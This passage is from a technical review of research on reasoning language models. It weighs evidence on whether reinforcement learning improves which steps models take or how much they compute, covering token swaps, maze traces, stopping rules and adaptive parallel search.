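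The types of step that triggered steering make this a real concern. For ORZ-32B on MATH-500, two types of calculation step accounted for 49% of the steered positions. For ORZ-0.5B, 28% were "Answer Declarations", so some of that hybrid's gain may come from getting the base model to state an answer at all. A steered token in a calculation could still reflect a good decision to calculate something at that point, but the published categories don't separate that decision from carrying out the calculation.

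Venhoff and colleagues reply that a few vectors, applied to a small share of tokens, carry too little information to reveal the answers. A rough count doesn't support this. If 12% of the tokens in a 500-token solution are steered, choosing one of 15 types for each of the 60 interventions can convey up to 234 bits, and choosing their positions can convey about 260 more. A whole number from 0 to 999 takes only 10 bits. A better reply is that each vector was fitted to thousands of questions at once, so it's hard to see how it could encode the answer to a particular one. That makes leaked answers unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that the vectors make small corrections along the way.

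A stricter version of the experiment would train a small classifier to choose the steps from the base model's activations alone, and then run without the reasoning model. If recovery stayed high, that would show that a small classifier can learn when to take each step.

The experiment also doesn't hold the amount of computation equal. All three models had the same limit of 2,048 tokens, but they didn't have to use the same number. If steering led the base model to write longer solutions, part of the recovery comes from additional serial computation. With a limit this low, though, the reasoning models' lead can't have come from traces of 10,000 tokens or more.

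Prompts may account for some of the gap too. The base model and the hybrid received only the question, while the reasoning models were also instructed to reason step by step. Ord found a training gain of only 6 points on the hardest MATH problems at an equal number of tokens, but his starting model was a finished commercial assistant. An untuned base model given only the question has much more room to improve, and ordinary instruction training might produce part of the 34.7 points without any reinforcement learning on reasoning.

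All the benchmarks are school or competition mathematics, and the types of step reflect this. Venhoff and colleagues accept that this bias makes the method hard to test on other subjects.

### Swapping single tokens

A more direct experiment exchanges tokens between the two models instead of using vectors. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team had the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, write solutions to AIME problems. Wherever its next-token probabilities differed by more than a set threshold from those of a version trained by reinforcement learning, the trained model supplied the token and the base model continued from there. The team also did the reverse, putting the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions.

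The researchers used two trained versions of the model. SimpleRL was trained with a restrictive form of GRPO, and DAPO with a less restrictive method that lets a model move further from its starting point. The table shows results for AIME 2024. Its percentages of tokens exclude cases where the swap made no difference.

| Trained model | Direction of the swap | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
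|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens into base model's text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model's tokens into trained model's text | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's tokens into base model's text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model's tokens into trained model's text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a few per cent of the tokens was enough to produce or remove the whole gain. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps.

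Small improvements in the model's choices can have this effect. Suppose a solution passes ten points where the model must choose well, and one bad choice ruins it. If the base model chooses well 78% of the time, it succeeds in $0.78^{10}$, or 8%, of its attempts. A trained model that chooses well 87% of the time succeeds in 25%, about three times as often, even if the two models agree almost everywhere else. If the trained model makes only five of the ten choices and the base model makes the rest, 14% of attempts succeed.

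The trained model's top-ranked token was usually one the base model already ranked highly. Even where the two models differed noticeably, it was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning mostly makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely. Supervised training on worked solutions changed token probabilities at far more positions than reinforcement learning did, which is broadly consistent with the contrast Venhoff and colleagues draw between reinforcement learning and distillation.

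There is also some evidence that the swaps improve choices more than calculations. The models agreed mostly on numerals, operators and other mathematical notation, while their disagreements included many ordinary words and terms used in reasoning. But many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, so the experiment doesn't show that each one was a choice of reasoning step. They could be small differences in wording that happen to make a good continuation more likely.

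The swaps also seem to change how much the model writes. The counts and percentages in the table imply solutions of roughly 3,600 tokens when DAPO's tokens go into the base model's text, and roughly 1,700 when the base model's tokens go into DAPO's. For SimpleRL, the lengths are about 1,000 and 600. One swapped token can turn a final answer into another attempt, which uses more compute. The experiment shows that a few learned decisions control the gain, but some of those decisions may work by making the solution longer.

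*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also recovers the accuracy of trained models by replacing a small number of tokens. It compares several ways of choosing these tokens. The method that needed the fewest replacements used the change in a token's log probability from training, which includes the direction of the change as well as its size.

### Reasoning behaviours that help reinforcement learning

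If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use what it can already do, it should work poorly on a model that rarely shows the useful behaviours. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, using an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They gave two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

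Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the traces: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all of them more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. To find out whether this caused the difference, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate a small set of example solutions that displayed the behaviours, and trained Llama on these before repeating the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen.

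A set of examples with only wrong solutions helped Llama as much as a set with correct ones that showed the same behaviours. Llama evidently learned a way of working from the examples rather than the answers. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning then strengthened checking and backtracking and reduced the other two, as we would expect of a policy that comes to favour the more valuable computations.

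Two control sets tested whether longer traces alone were enough. One had empty chains of thought, and the other had meaningless placeholder tokens in chains as long as the real examples. Models first trained on either set reached only about 30 to 35%, no better than the original Llama. So Llama couldn't benefit from more tokens until it had useful things to write in them. In the earlier split of the gain, this is an interaction, because neither the extra length nor the reinforcement learning did much without the behaviours.

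The placeholder control is a slightly unfair test of the compute explanation, because it trains the model to fill its trace with tokens that, like filler dots, add no serial depth. Gandhi and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test. They prepared two sets of mathematical text from the web, one rich in the four behaviours and the other nearly free of them, and had a language model rewrite both in the same question-and-answer format. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens. Llama trained on the first set then matched Qwen under reinforcement learning, while Llama trained on the second improved little.

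This is good evidence that the behaviours help a model learn from reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that they are the best use of a compute budget, because Gandhi and colleagues didn't compare the trained models with parallel sampling. In Qin and colleagues' comparison on the same puzzle, parallel sampling did better.

The result also suggests that pre-training deserves some of the credit. Qwen already had the behaviours before reinforcement learning, and Llama acquired them after training on a modest amount of ordinary text. Reinforcement learning made them more frequent and more useful, but it didn't produce them in a model that started without them, at least in 250 training steps.

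### Traces that have nothing to do with the question

The wrong solutions in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment were still attempts at the right puzzle. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further in *Beyond Semantics*, training models on problems paired with traces from other problems.

The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. For each maze, the researchers ran A*, a standard search algorithm, and recorded every square it considered or finished with. This record was the trace, which a program could check line by line. The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model was trained on only the solutions, another on each solution preceded by the trace for the same maze, and a third on each solution preceded by a trace from a different maze. They later repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base, a pre-trained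 model, on 50,000 mazes with the traces written out in English.

| Training examples | Small model, familiar mazes | Small model, unfamiliar mazes | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct trace, then solution | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Trace from another maze, then solution | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

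The unfamiliar mazes in the table have long corridors and few branches. For the small models, irrelevant traces worked about as well as correct ones. For models trained on cave-like mazes that contain loops, irrelevant traces worked much better, with a score of 89.1% on new mazes of that kind, against 56.2% for correct traces.

Reinforcement learning didn't make the traces more accurate either. It raised the small model trained on irrelevant traces from 83.3% to 99.5% on familiar mazes, but none of its traces became valid. The model trained on correct traces of cave-like mazes improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its right answers with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

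These results show that a trace can help without being a correct account of the reasoning. They also weaken any argument that depends only on reading traces, because a model that writes "let me check" may not be checking anything. *Position* (2025), by the same research group, argues on these grounds that people should stop describing such tokens as thinking.

The agency explanation, however, requires that the model's choice of tokens affects what it can compute next, not that the traces make sense to a reader. *State over Tokens* (2025) draws the same distinction. It treats the tokens, whatever they mean as English, as a record that carries the state of a computation from one run of the network to the next.

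That can't be the whole explanation of the maze result, though. The researchers assigned the irrelevant traces at random, so a model that learned the data perfectly would write traces that contained no information about the maze it was solving and couldn't pass on intermediate results. The traces might still help by giving the network more room for parallel computation, as the filler dots did in Pfau and colleagues' experiments. That would support the simplest form of the compute explanation. Or they might help during training, by giving the small model far more text about mazes than the solutions alone. Testing the trained model without its trace would help to separate these possibilities.

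The results for Qwen3-8B are more relevant to reasoning models, which also begin with pre-training. Valmeekam and colleagues regard them as largely consistent with the rest, because the model trained on irrelevant traces far outperformed the original Qwen3-8B, which solved about 1% of the mazes. But the model trained only on solutions did as well or slightly better, so the extra tokens in the irrelevant traces didn't help. Correct traces raised accuracy on the unfamiliar mazes by 21 points, which shows that the content of the trace made a large difference for this pre-trained model.

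## Whether models choose well how much to compute

A reasoning model controls how much compute it uses on each question by choosing when to end its trace. If learned control helps, the model should keep reasoning as long as that raises its chance of being right, and then stop.

### Two questions and one budget

Suppose a model has ten attempts to share between two questions, and a program can check each answer. An attempt succeeds 90% of the time on the easy question and 20% of the time on the hard one. For a question with success rate $p$ that already has $n$ attempts planned, one more raises the chance of solving it by

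$$p(1-p)^n.$$

On the easy question, the first attempt adds 0.9, the second 0.09 and the third only 0.009. On the hard question, the first adds 0.2 and the eighth still adds 0.04. The best plan made in advance gives each attempt to the question where it adds most, which means two attempts for the easy question and eight for the hard one.

| Way of spending ten attempts | Easy question solved | Hard question solved | Expected number solved |
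|---|---|---|---|
| Five on each | 100% | 67% | 1.67 |
| Two on the easy one, eight on the hard one | 99% | 83% | 1.82 |
| Easy one first, moving on once it is solved | 100% | 86% | 1.86 |
| Hard one first, moving on once it is solved | 86% | 89% | 1.75 |

The even split wastes three attempts on the easy question, where they raise the chance of solving it by about one percentage point. The same attempts would add 16 points on the hard question.

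The hand-written adaptive rule of moving on after a success beats every fixed split of the budget if the easy question comes first. If the hard question comes first, repeated failures can use up the budget before the model reaches the easy one. To choose the order, the model needs some idea of each question's difficulty in advance, which it could learn in training.

Current models don't seem to choose well how much to compute. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave each of several open and frontier reasoning models a single compute budget for a set of questions. The models mostly worked in the order of presentation, used much of the budget on the early questions and ignored how much each question was worth. These tendencies grew stronger with more questions. Asking the models to plan first made them spread their compute more evenly, but not according to difficulty or value.

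Developers presumably reward most reasoning models for each question separately, so training never gave the models a reason to save compute for the next one. The failure shows that learned control doesn't extend to this new task, but it is weaker evidence about how well a model manages its compute within a single question.

### Longer thinking about facts

Questions about obscure facts are a useful test, because a model that doesn't know someone's birthday can't work it out. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without access to search. The study varied how much the models thought by changing effort settings or thinking budgets or, for the open models, by inserting "Wait" to make them continue.

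More reasoning rarely improved accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, with almost no change in accuracy. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points from low to medium effort but nothing more at high effort, although their traces more than doubled in length. Google's Gemini 2.5 models improved with larger budgets, but largely because the smallest budgets cut off their reasoning.

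Longer thinking often produced more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by over 15 points as its average trace grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens, and gpt-oss-20b's rose by 25 points. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. The model guessed more often without gaining any new information. A reward that counts only right answers would encourage this, because a wrong guess scores the same as declining to answer.

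In one example, gpt-oss-20b began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended fairly sure of the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues found that, when the model was wrong on SimpleQA, its final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high effort. The high-effort traces were over eight times as long, so the answer appeared after about three times as many tokens, and most of the additional thinking came after it.

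Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why longer thinking has little to offer here. Let $A$ be the right answer to a question about an arbitrary fact, $W$ the model's weights and $Z$ its trace. If $I(A;X)$ is the amount of information that $X$ contains about $A$, then

$$I(A;Z) \leq I(A;W),$$

because the trace can only rework what the weights already contain. The limit still leaves room for improvement, since a model may know more than its first answer shows, as in Yang and colleagues' factual tests. Zhao and colleagues also found that thinking can be better than not thinking at all, and that the benefit levels off as the trace grows.

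The experiment is a limited test of learned control because the researchers chose the effort levels and sometimes prevented the models from stopping. But at a given effort setting, the models still determine the length of each trace. With a good policy, they would have increased their thinking much less on questions where thinking didn't help.

### Continuing after the answer

Models also write more than they need to on easy mathematics problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1, wrote an average of 1,199 tokens on the easiest problems in MATH-500. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained it to write less where a shorter answer would do. It then averaged 619 tokens on these problems and got 95.8% of them right.

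Reasoning models adjust their output to difficulty to some extent, since R1 writes much more on hard competition problems than on simple ones. Its traces can be too long at every level of difficulty and still be longer where more thinking helps.

An overlong trace may only waste compute, or it may lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates these two cases and notes that most methods for shortening traces target the waste. The distinction matters for the dispute because removing the waste only saves compute, whereas better stopping could also raise accuracy if the model often abandons right answers.

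Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, looked for useful progress within the reasoning traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They divided each trace into episodes, starting a new one wherever the model wrote a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". They then cut each trace off after various numbers of episodes and made the model answer from its reasoning up to that point.

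On a set of olympiad problems, accuracy rose steadily in traces with 6 to 10 episodes, but in traces with 41 to 45, further episodes often added nothing and some made the answers worse. Selection could explain part of this, since a trace becomes that long only if the model hasn't settled on an answer earlier. But Qu and colleagues took a majority vote over several answers from the same shortened trace, and on these problems voting worked better than letting the model continue reasoning. The trace already contained useful information, and the model used its remaining compute less effectively than a simple fixed procedure would have.

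They blame reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. But the model in this test learned from R1's traces by supervised training, so the evidence about reinforcement learning is indirect.

### Rewarding progress instead of only the answer

Qu and colleagues measure waste by regret, which adds up how far a model falls short of the best possible policy at each point in the trace. Let $J_j$ be the chance that the model answers correctly if it has to stop after episode $j$, and $J_j^*$ the chance under the best policy with the same number of episodes. Over $k$ episodes, the regret is

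$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(J_j^* - J_j\right)\right].$$

Suppose two traces start with a 30% chance of success and reach 90% after four episodes. After each episode, the chances are 50%, 70%, 90% and 90% in the first trace, and 30%, 30%, 30% and 90% in the second. If the best policy always succeeds, their regrets, which add up how far each chance falls short of 100%, are 1.0 and 2.2. A reward based only on the final answer would be the same on average for both traces, but the first would be much more likely to succeed if the budget ran out early.

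Nobody knows the best policy for a real problem, so the training can't minimize regret directly. Qu and colleagues instead add a reward for progress,

$$r_j = J_j - J_{j-1},$$

which is the rise in the chance of success during episode $j$. This is the value of a computation from the theory of metareasoning, without the deduction for its cost. In the steady trace, the first three episodes earn 0.2 each. In the other, the first three earn nothing and the last earns 0.6.

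Their method is called meta-reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT). In the version built on GRPO, it works as follows:

1. The model writes part of a trace, and the program stops it after a random number of episodes.
2. From that point, the model writes several continuations. In half of them it answers immediately, and in the other half it keeps thinking.
3. The training compares the rewards of all these continuations, so thinking on becomes more probable where it beats answering at once.

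The table gives average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. DeepScaleR is a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with additional reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with a length penalty | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 54.5% | 55.0% | 50.8% | 55.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | not tested | 47.1% |

Qu and colleagues correctly describe the improvement as two to three times that from ordinary GRPO, but it amounts to about one percentage point. The saving in compute is larger. When the models voted over several traces, MRT needed 17% to 38% fewer tokens than GRPO for the same accuracy. But MRT required more compute during training, and they didn't test GRPO with the same amount.

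The length penalty shortened the traces more than MRT did but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, so shorter traces don't necessarily mean that a model has chosen well how much to compute. MRT's traces were only slightly shorter than GRPO's, perhaps because MRT neither rewards nor penalizes an episode that makes no progress.

### Learning whether to think at all

Shim and colleagues instead adjust the reward for brevity to each question's difficulty. Before training, the starting model attempts each question 16 times. Let $\alpha$ be its success rate, scaled by 0.9, and $\tau$ its average number of tokens. A right answer reached by thinking for $T$ tokens then earns 1 plus a bonus of

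$$0.05\,e^{-\alpha T/\tau},$$

while a right answer without thinking earns the full bonus of 0.05. Wrong answers earn no bonus. On a question that the starting model always solves, doubling a trace from its usual length reduces the bonus by 0.012. On a question that it solves one time in eight, the reduction is 0.005. If it never solves the question, length makes no difference.

The trained model learned to think more often on harder questions. It thought on about 20% of its attempts at the easiest MATH-500 problems and on over 70% of its attempts at the hardest. On OlympiadBench, it answered 15% of the questions without thinking, and its pass@3 on those was 90.5%, compared with 57.5% on the others.

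The next table shows how this affected scores on harder and easier problems. GSM-Plus contains grade-school problems with altered wording or numbers. All scores are pass@3.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Tokens | GSM-Plus | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (starting model) | 46.0% | 14,195 | 79.4% | 590 |
| AdaptThink | 44.7% | 5,806 | 83.6% | 716 |
| When2Think | 56.0% | 10,236 | 85.7% | 1,052 |
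| DeepScaleR | 58.0% | 8,473 | 85.4% | 1,358 |

When2Think scored 10 points higher than its starting model on AIME 2024 and used 28% fewer tokens. But DeepScaleR, trained on the same data with ordinary reinforcement learning, scored two points higher than When2Think with even fewer tokens. That score difference is within the noise, so the special reward has no clear advantage on AIME. When2Think also chose to think on every AIME question, so its choice between thinking and answering directly did not contribute to the gain. The advantage appears on GSM-Plus, where When2Think matched DeepScaleR with 23% fewer tokens.

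AdaptThink learned whether to think, but not for how long. It skipped thinking on about half of its attempts at AIME 2024 and scored slightly below the starting model. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) trained a model of the same size to begin each response by choosing no, brief or long reasoning. That model used 76% fewer tokens on grade-school problems, so there too most of the saving was on easy questions.

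DeepScaleR's result is better evidence for the agency explanation than any of the special rewards. It scores 12 points higher than R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2024 while writing 40% fewer tokens, so a larger inference budget can't explain the improvement. Some of the reduction in tokens may come from an early training phase that limited traces to about 8,000 tokens and taught the model to finish within that limit. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had also already learned to reason from R1's traces, so the comparison doesn't explain why R1 beats its base model. And DeepScaleR may be taking more accurate steps as well as stopping sooner.

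### Stopping rules that need no training

Some hand-written rules save at least as much compute as these learned policies. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the interest in allocating inference compute strategically to Snell and colleagues (2024), who matched the amount and kind of compute to a question's estimated difficulty. Parallel-Probe avoids having to estimate difficulty first by monitoring the answers as they develop.

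It starts 64 traces at once and interrupts them every 500 tokens for a provisional answer. After a warm-up period, it applies two rules:

- If the majority answer has stayed the same for a set number of checks, it stops all the traces and returns that answer.
- If one trace has disagreed with the majority for a set number of checks, it drops that trace.

Zheng and colleagues compared this with voting over 64 complete traces and with Adaptive-Consistency, a rule from 2023 that draws traces one at a time and stops when they agree strongly enough. They used Qwen3 models in thinking mode. The table shows total tokens per problem and average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and another 2025 contest.

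| Model | Vote over 64 traces | Adaptive-Consistency | Parallel-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.8%, 946,000 | 22.8%, 680,000 | 23.3%, 735,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.0%, 1,071,000 | 47.0%, 557,000 | 45.1%, 795,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.8%, 1,048,000 | 66.7%, 342,000 | 66.8%, 789,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.6%, 1,101,000 | 68.6%, 399,000 | 68.5%, 825,000 |

Adaptive-Consistency, the older rule, saved 28% to 67% of the tokens with no real loss of accuracy, compared with 22% to 26% for Parallel-Probe. But it is slower because it generates the traces in sequence. For Qwen3-8B, it has to generate 399,000 tokens one after another, whereas the longest trace under Parallel-Probe averages 22,000.

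Zheng and colleagues simulated all the rules on traces they had already collected, which makes the comparison fair. A working version would also have to generate the provisional answers, which took a lot of extra compute in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping*.

The effect of a stopping rule on accuracy depends heavily on the signal it uses. When each of the 64 traces stopped as soon as its own provisional answer settled, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 68.6% to 63.2%. A single trace can settle on a wrong answer that it would later have corrected, while agreement across many traces is a safer signal. On average, the final majority answer first took the lead when the traces had reached only 31% of the longest trace's length.

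These rules reduce the compute that voting uses but don't raise the highest accuracy it can reach. The results therefore show that simple adaptive rules can replace much of what a model might learn about when to stop, but they don't show that such rules could make a base model as accurate as a reasoning model.

### Learning when to branch

The most direct test of learned allocation is to give a model control over parallel as well as serial computation. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds two actions to the usual choice of the next token. The model uses "spawn" to start several child threads and tell each what to work on. A child uses "join" to end its work and return a short message to the parent, which then continues. This differs from majority voting because the branches start and rejoin inside a single trace instead of meeting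 only at the end, as noted in *ThreadWeaver* (2025), which describes a later system of the same kind.

Pan and colleagues trained models with 228 million parameters from scratch to solve four-number versions of Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The training data was 500,000 searches written by a program. Some models learned ordinary serial searches, and others learned searches that divide the work among threads. Each thread could hold at most 4,096 tokens.

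At equal total tokens, serial search did better below about 4,000 tokens, because the branching model spent some of its tokens on managing threads. At 20,000 tokens, the branching model solved 80.1% of the puzzles, compared with 66.6% for a vote over seven serial searches. The serial model's pass@8 was 68.4% with about 24,000 tokens, so even a perfect checker picking the best of its eight answers wouldn't have closed the gap. The test couldn't include a single serial search of 20,000 tokens, because that wouldn't fit in the serial model's memory.

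This 13.5-point lead over voting shows the value of coordinating the search, but it came before any reinforcement learning. The model had learned to branch by imitating a program that people wrote, and the researchers set the number of threads, so the lead comes largely from human design.

Pan and colleagues then applied GRPO, which raised accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%. The average number of child threads rose from 6.1 to 8.2, and total tokens rose by 52.5%. To find out whether the model had also learned to search better, they repeated the comparison with the number of threads set to the maximum of ten:

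| Number of threads | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 75.5% | 83.4% |
| Set to ten | 83.2% | 83.3% |

Instructing the untrained policy to use ten threads raised its score by 7.7 points, 97% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues conclude that the training helped mainly by increasing compute, not by improving decisions within a fixed budget. In another of their headline results, the branching model scored 83.4% and serial search scored 60.0% after the same training, but the branching model used more compute. Each thread was limited to 4,096 tokens, and the branching model ran about nine threads, writing some 16,000 tokens in total.

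Of the experiments designed to teach control, this one most clearly supports the compute explanation, but its scope is narrow. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle and did not penalise extra threads, so training did little to encourage saving compute on easy puzzles. The model was also tiny and had no pre-training on ordinary text. It had already learned a competent search strategy by imitation, so reinforcement learning had less to add than it would have with a general base model.

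### How much of the benefit needs learning

Most of the measured benefit of choosing how much to compute seems to come from adaptivity itself, rather than from learning a policy. Adaptive-Consistency reduces the compute used for voting by up to two-thirds with a one-line rule. MRT, which learns its policy, has smaller savings of 17% to 38% over ordinary GRPO. However, the two savings are measured against different baselines, and none of these experiments compared a learned policy with a good hand-written rule on the same model at the same budget.

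Learning has a clearer advantage when the system can draw only a few samples. A voting rule can't measure agreement until the model has written several traces, whereas When2Think decides whether to think before the model has written any. A policy like this can therefore save compute on a single attempt at an easy question. But this ability made no difference on AIME, where the gap between base and reasoning models is large. The evidence that models choose well how many steps to take is weak, so if learned control explains much of that gap, it must do so mainly through which steps they take.
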